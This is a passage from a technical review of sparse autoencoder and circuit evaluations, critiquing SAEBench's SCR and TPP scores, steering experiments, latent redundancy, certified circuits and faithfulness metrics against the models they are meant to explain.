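SCR also provides no evidence about why gender and profession are correlated in the world, because the evaluator creates the correlation by selecting biographies and then removes it for the test.

Four of SAEBench's eight SCR tasks use biographies, with pairs of professions such as professor and nurse or surgeon and psychologist. The other four use pairs of product categories in Amazon reviews, with the review's sentiment as the spurious signal. The biography tasks may be easier than they look. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, the critique discussed in the previous section, found that deleting gendered words could remove the bias about as well as a dictionary.

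### Removing profession to recover gender

The SCR formula works equally well with gender and profession swapped, and the 2024 paper used it both ways. On Pythia-70M, the probes relied mostly on gender, so Karvonen and colleagues ablated gender latents to improve the prediction of profession. On Gemma-2-2B, the probes relied mostly on profession. Ablating gender latents would have changed little, so the researchers ablated profession latents to improve the prediction of gender. The table gives percentage accuracies on balanced data before and after the most successful ablation.

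| Model and professions | Gender, before and after | Profession, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, professor and nurse | 77 and 52 | 72 and 91 |
| Pythia-70M, architect and journalist | 86 and 53 | 63 and 88 |
| Gemma-2-2B, professor and nurse | 64 and 83 | 86 and 65 |
| Gemma-2-2B, architect and journalist | 69 and 94 | 80 and 55 |

Improving profession accuracy almost always lowers gender accuracy, and vice versa, because no answer for a male nurse or a female professor can match both.

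For professors and nurses, the ablation raised the targeted accuracy by 19 points on both models. If the oracle's accuracy were 95 per cent, Pythia-70M's result would score 0.83 and Gemma-2-2B's 0.61. But anyone who wanted a profession classifier would consider the Gemma-2-2B result a failure, because the ablation lowered profession accuracy from 86 to 65 per cent. Scored on profession with the same assumed oracle, the result would be (65 − 86) / (95 − 86), or −2.33.

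Choosing the direction this way makes sense for comparing dictionaries, since an evaluator should be able to remove either concept if a dictionary separates the two. But the "spurious" signal can then be the one a designer would want to keep. SAEBench describes gender as the spurious signal in the biographies, but if its software still removes whichever signal the probe relies on more, some of its Gemma-2-2B scores also measure the recovery of gender.

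Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores rest on "subjective hypotheses" about what an SAE should learn, and that the human concepts behind them may not match the model's own representations. A dictionary could represent the model faithfully and still score badly if the model has no separate direction for a profession. The scores also don't measure latents unrelated to the labelled concepts.

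### Targeted Probe Perturbation

SCR needs data in which two signals can be correlated, while Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), from the same 2024 paper, needs only texts sorted into several classes. SAEBench uses five professions (accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker) and five product categories. It trains one probe per class, selects the latents with the largest positive attributions for that class, and measures how much ablating them degrades each probe's performance.

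Let Aⱼ be the accuracy of the probe for class j, and let Aᵢⱼ be its accuracy after the ablation of the latents for class i. The score is

TPP = mean over i = j of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ) − mean over i ≠ j of (Aⱼ − Aᵢⱼ)

This is the average loss of accuracy for the targeted probes minus the average loss for the others. Both SAEBench and the earlier paper print the differences in reverse, as Aᵢⱼ − Aⱼ, which would give a successful ablation a negative score. Their explanations make clear that the version above is the intended one, and *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* also describes it as lost accuracy.

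Suppose every probe starts at 95 per cent accuracy. If ablating the dentist latents lowers the dentist probe to 65 per cent and the other probes to 93, and the other classes behave the same way, the TPP score is 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. The score is zero if the ablations damage all the probes equally or damage none of them. A dictionary therefore also scores badly if it spreads a concept over more latents than the test ablates. For the standard Gemma-2-2B dictionary with about 65,000 latents, Chanin measured an average TPP of 0.025 with 10 latents ablated and 0.345 with 500.

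As with SCR, the ablation affects the evaluator's probes, not the language model's output. A dentist probe might rely on words about dentistry or on something that merely co-occurs with dentists in the data, and ablating latents for either would count as a success. *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning* (2025) interprets higher TPP scores as a sign of more "causally isolated features". This is accurate if "causally" refers to the effect on the probes, but a reader could easily take it to refer to the effect on the model.

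TPP can even be high for a model that has learned nothing. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-1B and on a copy with random weights, and the SAEs for the random copy had higher TPP scores. They warn against comparing the two sets of scores, because probes on the random model start from a lower accuracy. But the random copy's predictions were essentially random, so the result shows that a high score doesn't require a model that uses the concepts.

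### Results by design

The original ReLU design did worst in most of SAEBench's comparisons, including loss recovered, absorption, RAVEL, SCR and TPP. The Matryoshka SAE, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, did best on absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, SCR and TPP, but slightly worse than TopK and BatchTopK on loss recovered. These results are for dictionaries with about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B and an L0 between 40 and 200. Of the five scores on which the Matryoshka SAE led, only RAVEL depends on the language model's output, so most of its advantage is in matching and separating concepts that people have labelled.

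As dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, SCR scores fell for most designs but generally rose for Matryoshka SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that wide dictionaries of the other designs split concepts into narrower ones, so ablating a fixed number of latents removes less of the original concept. However, the pattern remained when they varied the number of ablated latents.

However, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the others above an L0 of 200, and their lead on SCR disappeared on the smaller model Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this disappearance to that model's weaker representations of concepts such as professions. If so, the SCR score depends partly on what the language model has learned, not just on the dictionary.

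Chanin's audit raises a more basic doubt about SCR and TPP. Repeated SCR tests of the same dictionary varied so much that, with ten latents ablated, a difference of less than about 0.03 between two single runs means little. Karvonen and colleagues report that hierarchical designs led by 30 to 40 per cent on SCR and absorption. Noise probably doesn't explain a lead that large, at least on SCR, but it could explain smaller differences between similar designs. When Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka SAE from three random seeds each, a different variant scored highest on SCR for each seed.

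Even a repeatable difference in scores may not reflect a difference in quality. On the artificial data, Chanin compared each score with how closely the dictionary's directions matched the true ones. The correlation for SCR was +0.65 with 10 latents ablated but −0.64 with 500, so better dictionaries tended to score worse at 500. In variants of the artificial data, SCR's correlation with 10 latents ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. TPP's correlation with 10 latents was −0.03. TPP tracked quality better when the test used concepts so rare that the dictionary wouldn't be expected to learn them, which is the opposite of what a good score should do.

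The two scores also didn't improve consistently with training. In the 2024 paper, both rose on average as SAEs trained, but in Chanin's longer runs on Gemma-2-2B, TPP with 50 or more latents ablated fell for every SAE, and SCR with 10 latents fell for both BatchTopK dictionaries. The language-model judge in the 2024 paper may account for part of the difference. Without it, an untrained ReLU SAE did relatively well on TPP, which Karvonen and colleagues attributed to its roughly 9,000 active latents. A high initial number of active latents doesn't explain the declines in Chanin's BatchTopK dictionaries, because their L0 is fixed from the start.

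Chanin recommends against using SCR and TPP to evaluate SAEs. His findings for real models come mainly from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and the artificial data may differ from real activations in ways that matter. Even so, a dictionary with exactly the right concepts should not score lower than one without them. The table therefore describes what a high score would show if the test worked as intended.

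| Score | What a high value means | Is the concept used by the model? | Is it the intended signal or a cause in the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | A few latents match a labelled concept | Not tested | Not tested, and a proxy can score well |
| Automated interpretability | Latents match their descriptions | Not tested | Not tested |
| Absorption | Main latents match a probe's direction for a first letter | Not tested | Not tested |
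| Loss recovered | The reconstruction preserves the model's output | Tested only for the dictionary as a whole | Not tested |
| Unlearning | Forcing latents to negative values changes the model's answers | Partly, since latents never take these values normally | Not tested |
| RAVEL | Transferring latents changes one answer and leaves others alone | Yes, for the attributes tested | Not tested, and success means a false answer |
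| SCR | Ablating latents makes a probe rely less on one of two signals | Not tested | Not tested, since the evaluator chooses which signal to remove |
| TPP | Ablating latents damages one probe more than others | Not tested | Not tested |

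## When recognising a concept and affecting the output come apart

Most benchmark scores measure either how well latents match a concept or what happens when someone changes them. Several experiments have measured both for the same dictionaries, and some for the same latents. Many of them use steering, in which a researcher sets a latent to a high value, runs the rest of the model and checks whether the latent's concept becomes more prominent in the output.

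### Four concepts with adjustable correlations

Mueller and colleagues needed sentences whose concepts they knew in advance, so they generated them from a probabilistic grammar, a set of rules that builds sentences through random choices. Each sentence had labels for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They used 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

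They then correlated science with positive sentiment by increasing the share of training sentences that had both. At a correlation of 1, the two labels always agree, as gender and profession do in the ambiguous set. The test sentences had no such correlation, so they served the same purpose as the balanced set. A latent that tracked positive sentiment as well as science would match the science label less well on the test sentences.

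They trained ReLU, TopK and sparse shift autoencoders on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, along with SpADE, which makes weaker assumptions about how concepts are arranged in the activation space. The language models stayed frozen, so the correlation could affect only the dictionaries. For comparison, they used public SAEs trained on general text and a separate supervised linear probe for each value of each concept.

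### Measuring recognition

The first score is the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which comes from causal representation learning. For each value, such as "science", the researchers find the latent whose activation correlates best with the label in the training data. They then measure that latent's correlation with the label on the test set. The MCC averages these correlations over the values of each concept and then over the four concepts. It equals 1 if every value has a latent that correlates perfectly with it.

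Probes did much better than the dictionaries until the correlation reached 0.9. The scores of probes and SpADE held steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell. The MCC of the sparse shift autoencoders stayed steady up to a correlation of 1. Mueller and colleagues conclude that, with the right design, correlated concepts may cause little trouble unless the correlation is nearly perfect.

But the MCC could stay steady even if the latents fail on the correlated pair. Science is one of four domains and positive sentiment one of three sentiments, so together they contribute only 1/16 + 1/12, or about 15 per cent, of the average. If the researchers choose latents on the correlated data, they must also choose the same latent for both concepts when the correlation is 1, because the labels are identical. On test data where the two concepts are uncorrelated, the squares of a latent's correlations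 with them cannot add up to more than 1, so a latent that tracks both equally well cannot have a correlation above 0.71 with either.

Four further scores help to explain why the MCCs were far from perfect. Disentanglement measures whether each latent is informative about only one concept. Let Pᵢⱼ be concept j's share of latent i's total importance for predicting the concepts. With four concepts, the latent's score is

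Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log₄ Pᵢⱼ

This is 1 if the latent helps to predict only one concept, 0.5 if it is equally important for two, and 0 if it is equally important for all four. Completeness is the same calculation done for each concept across the latents, and is high if the concept depends on few of them. Informativeness is the accuracy of a probe that can use every latent, and explicitness measures how simple such a probe can be.

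All the dictionaries scored high on disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but fairly low on completeness. Most latents were therefore specific to one concept, but each concept was spread over several latents. When the researchers limited how many latents a probe could use, its performance generally levelled off at about ten latents, but with ReLU dictionaries it was still improving at 50.

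### Steering moved other concepts too

These scores led Mueller and colleagues to expect that steering a latent would not affect unrelated concepts. They expected any failure to be a weak effect on the intended concept, because other latents also represented it.

They tested this by steering the best latent for each value, the same one that the MCC uses, to five times its maximum activation. A separate set of probes on the model's final layer measured how the log-odds of every value changed. Let Sᵢⱼ be the change in value j after steering the latent for value i. The two scores are

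selectivity of latent i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of value i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

Suppose that steering the science latent changes the log-odds of science by 2 and the log-odds of other concepts' values by a total of 5. Its selectivity is 2/5, or 0.4. Independence compares the science latent's effect on science with the effects of other latents on science. Both scores leave out other values of the same concept, such as news, because making a sentence more scientific should make it less like news. Neither score has an upper limit.

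The table gives the averages, with the best single result in brackets.

| Dictionary and training correlation | Independence, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Independence, Gemma-2-2B | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU, 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| TopK, 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
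| TopK, 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Sparse shift, 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift, 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering raised the intended concept but also changed others. Steering a domain's latent can affect seven values of other concepts. At a selectivity of 0.29, each of those values changes, on average, about half as much as the domain itself. At 0.84, the highest average in the table, each changes about a sixth as much.

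The correlation in the dictionary's training data doesn't seem to be the main cause. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 lowered both TopK scores on Pythia-70M but raised both on Gemma-2-2B.

A complete correlation may have more visible effects. In one example, researchers steered a science latent while Gemma-2-2B continued the phrase "Once upon a time". When the latent came from a dictionary trained without the correlation, the story was about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. When it came from a dictionary trained at a correlation of 1, the story was about a "brave little girl" with a heart condition. The word "brave" would fit a latent that had absorbed some positive sentiment, though a single pair of stories is weak evidence.

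The experiment shows that a latent can respond specifically to one concept and still affect others. It is less informative about how the models normally work, because five times a latent's maximum activation is well outside its usual range. The sentences are also much less varied than ordinary text, and all four concepts are simple categories. The design comes closer than most to separating an intended signal from a proxy, because the test set shows whether a latent for science also tracks sentiment. But neither language model performed a task that required using one rather than the other, so the experiment doesn't show which one a classifier would rely on.

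### Additive effects

Latents might disturb unrelated concepts because they interact inside the model. Mueller and colleagues tested this by steering two latents separately and then together. They call the latents disjoint if the joint effect equals the sum of the separate effects. Suppose steering the sentiment latent raises the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2, and steering the science latent raises them by 0.8. If steering both raises them by 2.8, the latents are disjoint, but the science latent isn't selective, because it affects sentiment.

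The latents were almost perfectly disjoint. The sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect with an R² (where 1 is perfect prediction) of at least 0.98 for every dictionary, model and correlation in the main test. For the sparse shift autoencoders, this additivity is probably just arithmetic. They and the probes that measure the effects both work on the final layer, and two changes to an activation always have additive effects on a linear score computed from it. The other dictionaries work on a middle layer, so for them the result is evidence about how the later layers respond.

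Interaction therefore doesn't explain the side effects, so showing that two latents don't interact doesn't establish that they control separate concepts. In the biographies, a gender latent and a profession latent could have additive effects and both still change the score for "nurse".

### Input latents and output latents

The latents that best recognise a concept may be the wrong ones to steer. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) distinguish input latents, which mainly reflect patterns in the text the model reads, from output latents, which mainly promote particular tokens in its output.

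Both of their scores start from the 20 tokens that a latent would promote most if its decoder direction skipped the remaining layers and went straight to the model's output, a shortcut called the logit lens. To compute the input score, they collect 20 to 100 sentences on which the latent fires strongly and note the token with the highest activation in each. The score is the fraction of those tokens that are among the 20 most promoted.

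For the output score, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly amplify the latent. They then take the best-ranked of the 20 tokens and calculate

P = (1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank among the model's predictions, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary. The output score is P with the latent amplified minus P without it. A token near the top of the ranking has an r/V close to zero, so the score is roughly the probability that the token gained.

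Arad and colleagues sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In roughly the last third, the pattern reversed. Latents in the layers between tended to score low on both, and few latents anywhere scored high on both.

One latent in layer 8 of the smaller model responds to the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 promotes the word "hair", with an output score of 0.81 but an input score of 0. Steering it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

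The scores measure only part of what "recognising" and "using" mean. An input score of zero means that the tokens on which a latent fires most strongly differ from the ones it promotes, but the latent could still fire reliably in contexts where hair is about to be mentioned. The token on which a latent fires most strongly may also not be the reason it fires, because attention can bring in information from earlier tokens.

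The output score measures whether a latent directly promotes particular words, so the model may still use a latent that scores low. For example, an early latent for "she" could determine a profession classifier's answer through later layers without making any of the latent's 20 tokens more likely after "In my experience,".

### Choosing latents for steering

The output score is useful for choosing which latents to steer. Arad and colleagues generated 50 short texts per latent and counted how often that latent's 20 tokens appeared. They appeared about 0.5 to 0.6 times per text on average for all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 times for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant improvement. This test favours the output score, since both measures use the same list of tokens.

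Arad and colleagues also used AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods in which a language model rates each generated text on how well it includes the concept, how fluent it is and how well it follows the instruction. The score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, with a maximum of 2. On the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 gave AxBench scores of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31. AxBench had originally reported 0.191 and 0.140 for SAEs, and Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold.

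Much of that improvement doesn't come from the filtering. Their unfiltered run scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, so filtering raised the scores by about 86 and 21 per cent respectively. Each latent is also paired with a concept, and discarding the latent removes that concept from the test. The filtered average therefore covers only the remaining concepts, while the averages for other methods cover all of them. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored above 1.07 at both layers.

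Choosing latents by their effect doesn't solve the problem that Mueller and colleagues found. They repeated their steering experiment with latents chosen by estimated effect on the final-layer probes instead of correlation with the labels. The effects were generally much larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. Selecting for a large effect on one concept doesn't exclude latents that also affect others.

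In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared interpretability and steering across whole dictionaries. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. For each SAE, they calculated the automated interpretability score from SAEBench and an AxBench steering score for 100 latents.

They measured agreement between the two scores with Kendall's τ. If there are no ties, this is the fraction of SAE pairs that the scores rank in the same order minus the fraction they rank in opposite orders. τ was 0.298, so the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65 per cent of the time. The relation was strongest in the sparsest dictionaries, with a τ of 0.54 at an L0 of about 50. At L0 values of 520 and 820, it was slightly negative but not reliably different from zero.

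Wang and colleagues then tried selecting latents by how much they change the model's confidence, measured as the change in −log p, where p is the probability of the most likely next token. If amplifying a latent raises p from 0.2 to 0.6, the change is −1.1. They ranked latents by the size of the change in either direction, tested several groups and kept the best group for each SAE.

| Average steering score | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
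|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an improvement of 52.52 per cent over selection by output score. That figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over no selection, averaged over the three models. In the table, their method's scores are 41, 37 and 13 per cent higher than those for selection by output score, or about 30 per cent higher on average. Keeping the best of several groups may also inflate their method's scores, if they used the same texts to choose the group and to score it.

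After the selection, τ fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability and steering diverge most among the most effective latents. However, they recalculated only the steering score for the selected latents, while the interpretability score still described the whole SAE. The result therefore shows that an SAE's average interpretability poorly predicts how well its best latents can steer, but not whether those latents are themselves hard to interpret.

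In both studies, the target is whatever the latent already appears to represent, such as hair, and success means getting the model to write about it. Neither study involves a proxy, so the experiments are evidence only about the first sense of "causal".

### Effects that vary with the context

A latent can also affect the output in a way that no single direction can summarise. Hoang and colleagues found this for latents active in tasks such as copying. They call these latents pointer-like, after variables in computer programs that refer to values stored elsewhere, and contrast them with value-like latents, which represent stable information such as facts about Paris.

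Value-like latents were selected by whether they change a city's country in RAVEL. The method, Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis, tests whether ablating a latent changes the output in the same direction across contexts. If it doesn't, the method looks for other patterns, such as a change of sign along one line, a few distinct groups, or a spread over a small number of directions.

Value-like latents had structured effects more often than pointer-like ones, but those effects usually spanned several directions. This makes sense for factual information, because removing information about Paris might make "France" less likely in one prompt and "French" less likely in another, even though the latent represents the same thing in both.

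Hoang and colleagues studied one layer of Gemma-2-2B. They also selected value-like latents for their effect on an answer and pointer-like latents for being active during a task, so part of the difference between the two kinds could come from how they were selected.

The result also limits what one can conclude from failed steering. Arad and colleagues compute their output score from a single neutral prompt and a fixed list of tokens. A latent that helps the model copy an earlier word would probably score close to zero, because the prompt contains nothing to copy, even if the model depends on the latent on other prompts.

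### When ablating one latent has no effect

If ablating a latent doesn't change the model's output, the latent seems to recognise a concept the model doesn't use. The usual reply is that other latents represent the same concept and compensate for the ablated one. This reply covers two different situations.

In the first case, several latents represent the concept, and each contributes a little. Suppose ten gender latents each add 0.2 to a classifier's score for women, and the classifier predicts "nurse" when the score is above 1. Ablating one latent lowers the score from 2 to 1.8 but changes no predictions, so measuring only accuracy would miss the effect.

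In the second case, one latent acts as a backup for another. Let u and v be the activations of two latents, both equal to 1 for women and 0 for men, and let the classifier's score be the smaller of u + v and 1. Ablating either latent alone leaves a woman's score at 1. Neither a more sensitive measure of the output nor a gradient-based estimate would detect an effect, because the score has saturated. But ablating both lowers the score to 0, so the classifier does use gender.

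There is good evidence that concepts are spread across latents. For simple concepts such as tense, Mueller and colleagues found low completeness scores, and their probes needed roughly ten latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing only the latents with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. Latents whose directions are similar to a probe's direction tended to steer about equally well, which suggests several of them share a concept.

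If a probe needs ten latents, all ten contain information about the concept, but the language model may not use them all. The RAVEL latents provide more direct evidence about effects on the output. To transfer a city's country, the selection procedure picked 12,900 latents from a ReLU dictionary of about 65,000, and 2,828 from a TopK dictionary of the same size. The effect is probably spread across fewer latents than these numbers suggest. About 40 per cent of the selected ReLU latents and 59 per cent of the TopK ones were active in fewer than eight of the contexts that Hoang and colleagues examined, so many of them can't have contributed often.

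The additive effects in the steering experiment don't rule out backups, because Mueller and colleagues steered pairs of latents for different concepts. Backups have non-additive effects, but testing for them would require ablating two latents for the same concept, separately and together.

Redundancy also can't explain why steering a science latent changes sentiment. It accounts for missing or weak effects, while the main problem in that experiment was effects on the wrong concepts.

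If redundancy explains why ablating one latent has no effect, ablating the whole group of latents that represent the concept should have one. That effect should also be larger than the effect of ablating a random group that is equally active on the same inputs. If ablating the group changes nothing, the concept could still be represented in latents outside the group or in the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. But a researcher who accepts that explanation after every null result could never conclude that a model doesn't use a concept.

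## How evaluations confuse the two senses, and how to separate them

A faithful explanation of a model reproduces the model's mistakes. If an evaluation scores explanations by whether they give correct answers, an explanation that leaves out a proxy the model uses can score higher than a faithful one. The opposite error is to fault a dictionary for containing a proxy that came from the model or from the classifier's training data.

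### Circuits that outperform the model

In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that stay the same when the examples used to find them change. Their main experiments on images use ResNet-101, a network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The circuits consist of the network's own channels, units that each respond to some visual pattern, not SAE latents. To find the circuit for crocodiles, an ordinary method scores 3,840 channels on 50 crocodile photographs and keeps the highest-scoring fraction in each layer.

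Certification repeats this search 1,000 times, each time dropping every photograph with probability p = 0.6. A channel enters the certified circuit only if there is strong statistical evidence that the search selects it in more than a fraction τ = 0.95 of such samples. The certified channels then stay in the circuit after any r changes to the set of photographs, where

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

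and the brackets mean rounding down. Here log 0.55 / log 0.6 is 1.17, so r is 1. With 99.9 per cent confidence, adding, removing or replacing one photograph leaves every certified channel in place.

Anani and colleagues then set all channels outside a circuit to zero and measured the accuracy of what remained. They used ordinary ImageNet photographs to find the circuits, and also tested them on four other collections. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

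| Test photographs | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 |
| ImageNet-A, chosen because they fool classifiers | 7 | 60 | 94 |
| OOD-CV, with unusual settings, poses and weather | 20 | 73 | 93 |
| ImageNet-C, blurred | 57 | 72 | 92 |
| ImageNet-O, of objects outside the 1,000 classes | 81 | 93 | 98 |

They conclude that certified circuits reflect the concept rather than the quirks of a dataset. In other words, they treat robustness to changed data as evidence of a good explanation.

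### What circuit accuracy measures

Let A(C, D) be the accuracy of circuit C on photographs D. The reported figure is

circuit accuracy = average over classes c of A(C_c, D_c)

The crocodile circuit is therefore tested only on photographs of crocodiles. The evaluator has to know the right answer to choose which circuit to run, while the full model has to find it among 1,000 classes. A subnetwork that labelled every photograph "crocodile" would score 100 per cent, because the measure doesn't count false alarms. Anani and colleagues explain that accuracy falls in large circuits because these include features that compete with the class, so part of the gain from pruning may come from removing evidence for other answers. Running the crocodile circuit on photographs of lizards and floating logs would show how large that part is.

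Two further choices favour the circuits. Anani and colleagues report each circuit's accuracy at the size that works best on each test collection, and choosing that size requires the labels of the shifted photographs. On ordinary ImageNet, they test the circuits on the same photographs they used to find the circuits.

The ImageNet-O result is especially hard to interpret. ImageNet-O photographs show objects that belong to none of the model's classes, so none of its labels can name the object shown. Anani and colleagues don't explain what counts as a correct answer there, so an accuracy of 98 per cent may reflect agreement with a wrong label.

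### Can a better subnetwork be a faithful account?

If the circuits recognise classes as well as the table suggests, they are right on about 94 per cent of ImageNet-A photographs, while the model is right on 7 per cent. They must therefore disagree with the model on at least 87 per cent of those photographs, and on at least 73 per cent of those in OOD-CV. A faithful account of the model would have to explain its wrong answers, but pruning removes the channels that produce them. Similarly, the profession term of the invented classifier 0.5P + 2G is always right on the balanced set, but it can't explain the classifier's answers, which all follow gender.

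Anani and colleagues define a sufficient circuit as one that preserves the model's predictions, but they measure agreement with the labels. The two measures can differ widely when the model is often wrong, but they coincide in the experiments with GPT-2 small on standard language tasks, where the model and the circuits all reach 100 per cent accuracy. Certified circuits are a clearer success there, because they reached that accuracy with 38 to 75 per cent fewer connections than ordinary ones.

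Other researchers have met the same ambiguity in a common measure called faithfulness:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is some measure of performance, C is the circuit, N is the full network and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. As Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) observe in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, researchers use this ratio both to find components that improve performance and to find all components that affect it, including harmful ones. They therefore split it into two scores. Let C_k be the circuit that keeps a proportion k of the network's connections:

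CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, for k from 0 to 1

A high CPR (circuit performance ratio) means that the circuits perform well. A CMD (circuit–model distance) of zero means that they match the model on the chosen measure. If m is accuracy and the fully ablated network is almost never right, the certified circuits for ImageNet-A have f = 0.94/0.07, or about 13. That would raise CPR but is about 12 away from the ideal value for CMD. (The benchmark itself compares the scores of two candidate answers instead of accuracies.)

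Ratios above 1 also occur in language models. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit that handles one kind of garden-path sentence (a sentence whose opening suggests the wrong grammatical structure). This means the circuit's preference between two continuations was about three and a half times as strong as the full model's. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) states that an ideal circuit replicates the model's behaviour and need not be the circuit that performs best.

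Matching the model on average isn't enough either. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) found that small changes in how researchers ablate the rest of the network strongly affect faithfulness scores. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes circuits of equal size where the more faithful one reproduced substantially less of the model's behaviour on new data. For the image circuits, a better test would compare the circuit's answer with the model's on every photograph, including those the model gets wrong, under more than one kind of ablation.

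### The case for stability

Anani and colleagues start from a weakness in circuit research. If replacing a few photographs of crocodiles with equally good ones produces a different circuit, the first circuit may describe the sample more than how the model recognises crocodiles. They argue that we can't expect such a circuit to work on unfamiliar photographs either.

Their evidence for the method's stability is good. In 40 repetitions with different random seeds, the overlap between certified circuits for the same class averaged 0.973, where 1 means identical. When they searched again on shifted photographs, certified circuits generally resembled their originals more closely than ordinary circuits did. Averaging over many samples doesn't explain the whole benefit, since keeping every channel selected in more than half of the 1,000 samples gave much lower accuracy. The benefit also depends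 on the architecture, since certification changed the best accuracy on a vision transformer by at most about 2 percentage points.

Stability under random deletion is still a weak test for detecting proxies. In the circuit for digital watches, certification dropped channels that respond to hands and wrists. But if every watch in the collection were on a wrist, the search would probably select those channels in every sample, and certification would keep them. Deleting photographs at random does not create a new environment, because the remaining photographs contain the same correlations, just as two random halves of a dataset do. The test may also reject a channel that the model relies on. For example, a channel that matters only for crocodiles under water may be unstable because few photographs show them.

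If the wrist channels were harming accuracy, as Anani and colleagues suggest, they affected the model's output, so they are causal features in the interpretability sense and an explanation of the model should include them. Removing them repairs the model, much as ablating gender latents does in SHIFT. The certified circuit shows that the network contains enough information to recognise a watch once the competing evidence is removed. This is useful to know, but it doesn't explain how the intact network arrives at its answers.

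### When the dictionary gets the blame

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report the most extensive test of dictionaries on changed data. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks and trained probes on Gemma-2-9B's activations at the last token of each text. As in SAEBench's sparse probing, an SAE probe used only the latents that differed most between positive and negative examples. The main baseline was logistic regression on the raw activations. They scored probes by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

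For eight tasks, probes trained on ordinary examples were tested on 300 altered ones. Three test sets were translations, three changed the form of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of standard language tasks. The SAE probes often did worse than the baseline. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues also found that SAE probes did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, which is partly why the team reduced its work on SAEs.

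The probes may have done worse on altered examples because they had picked latents for proxies. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on three tasks by having one language model describe each probe's eight latents and another rank the descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUC on altered examples by 0.024 for recognising the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for a question-answering task. It appears to have lowered the AUC by 0.077 for recognising politicians. Kantamneni and colleagues write "increases" for this result, but they conclude that the task needs all eight latents. All three changes were much smaller than the loss caused by the altered examples, so proxies were probably not the main problem.

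The "living room" task suggests another cause. Its best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, where it didn't fire on the translated phrase. This latent tracks the intended signal, but only in English. Kantamneni and colleagues also found that the eight latents' labels predicted robustness imperfectly. The latent with the highest AUC in French, 0.65, had a label about laboratory equipment and ranked last for relevance.

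The dictionary may be part of the problem, because the raw activations contained information that carried over better. But the dictionary may still have a latent for the French phrase that the probe, trained only on English, could not select. Training another probe on the same latents with French examples would show whether the latent is missing or the first probe just didn't select it.

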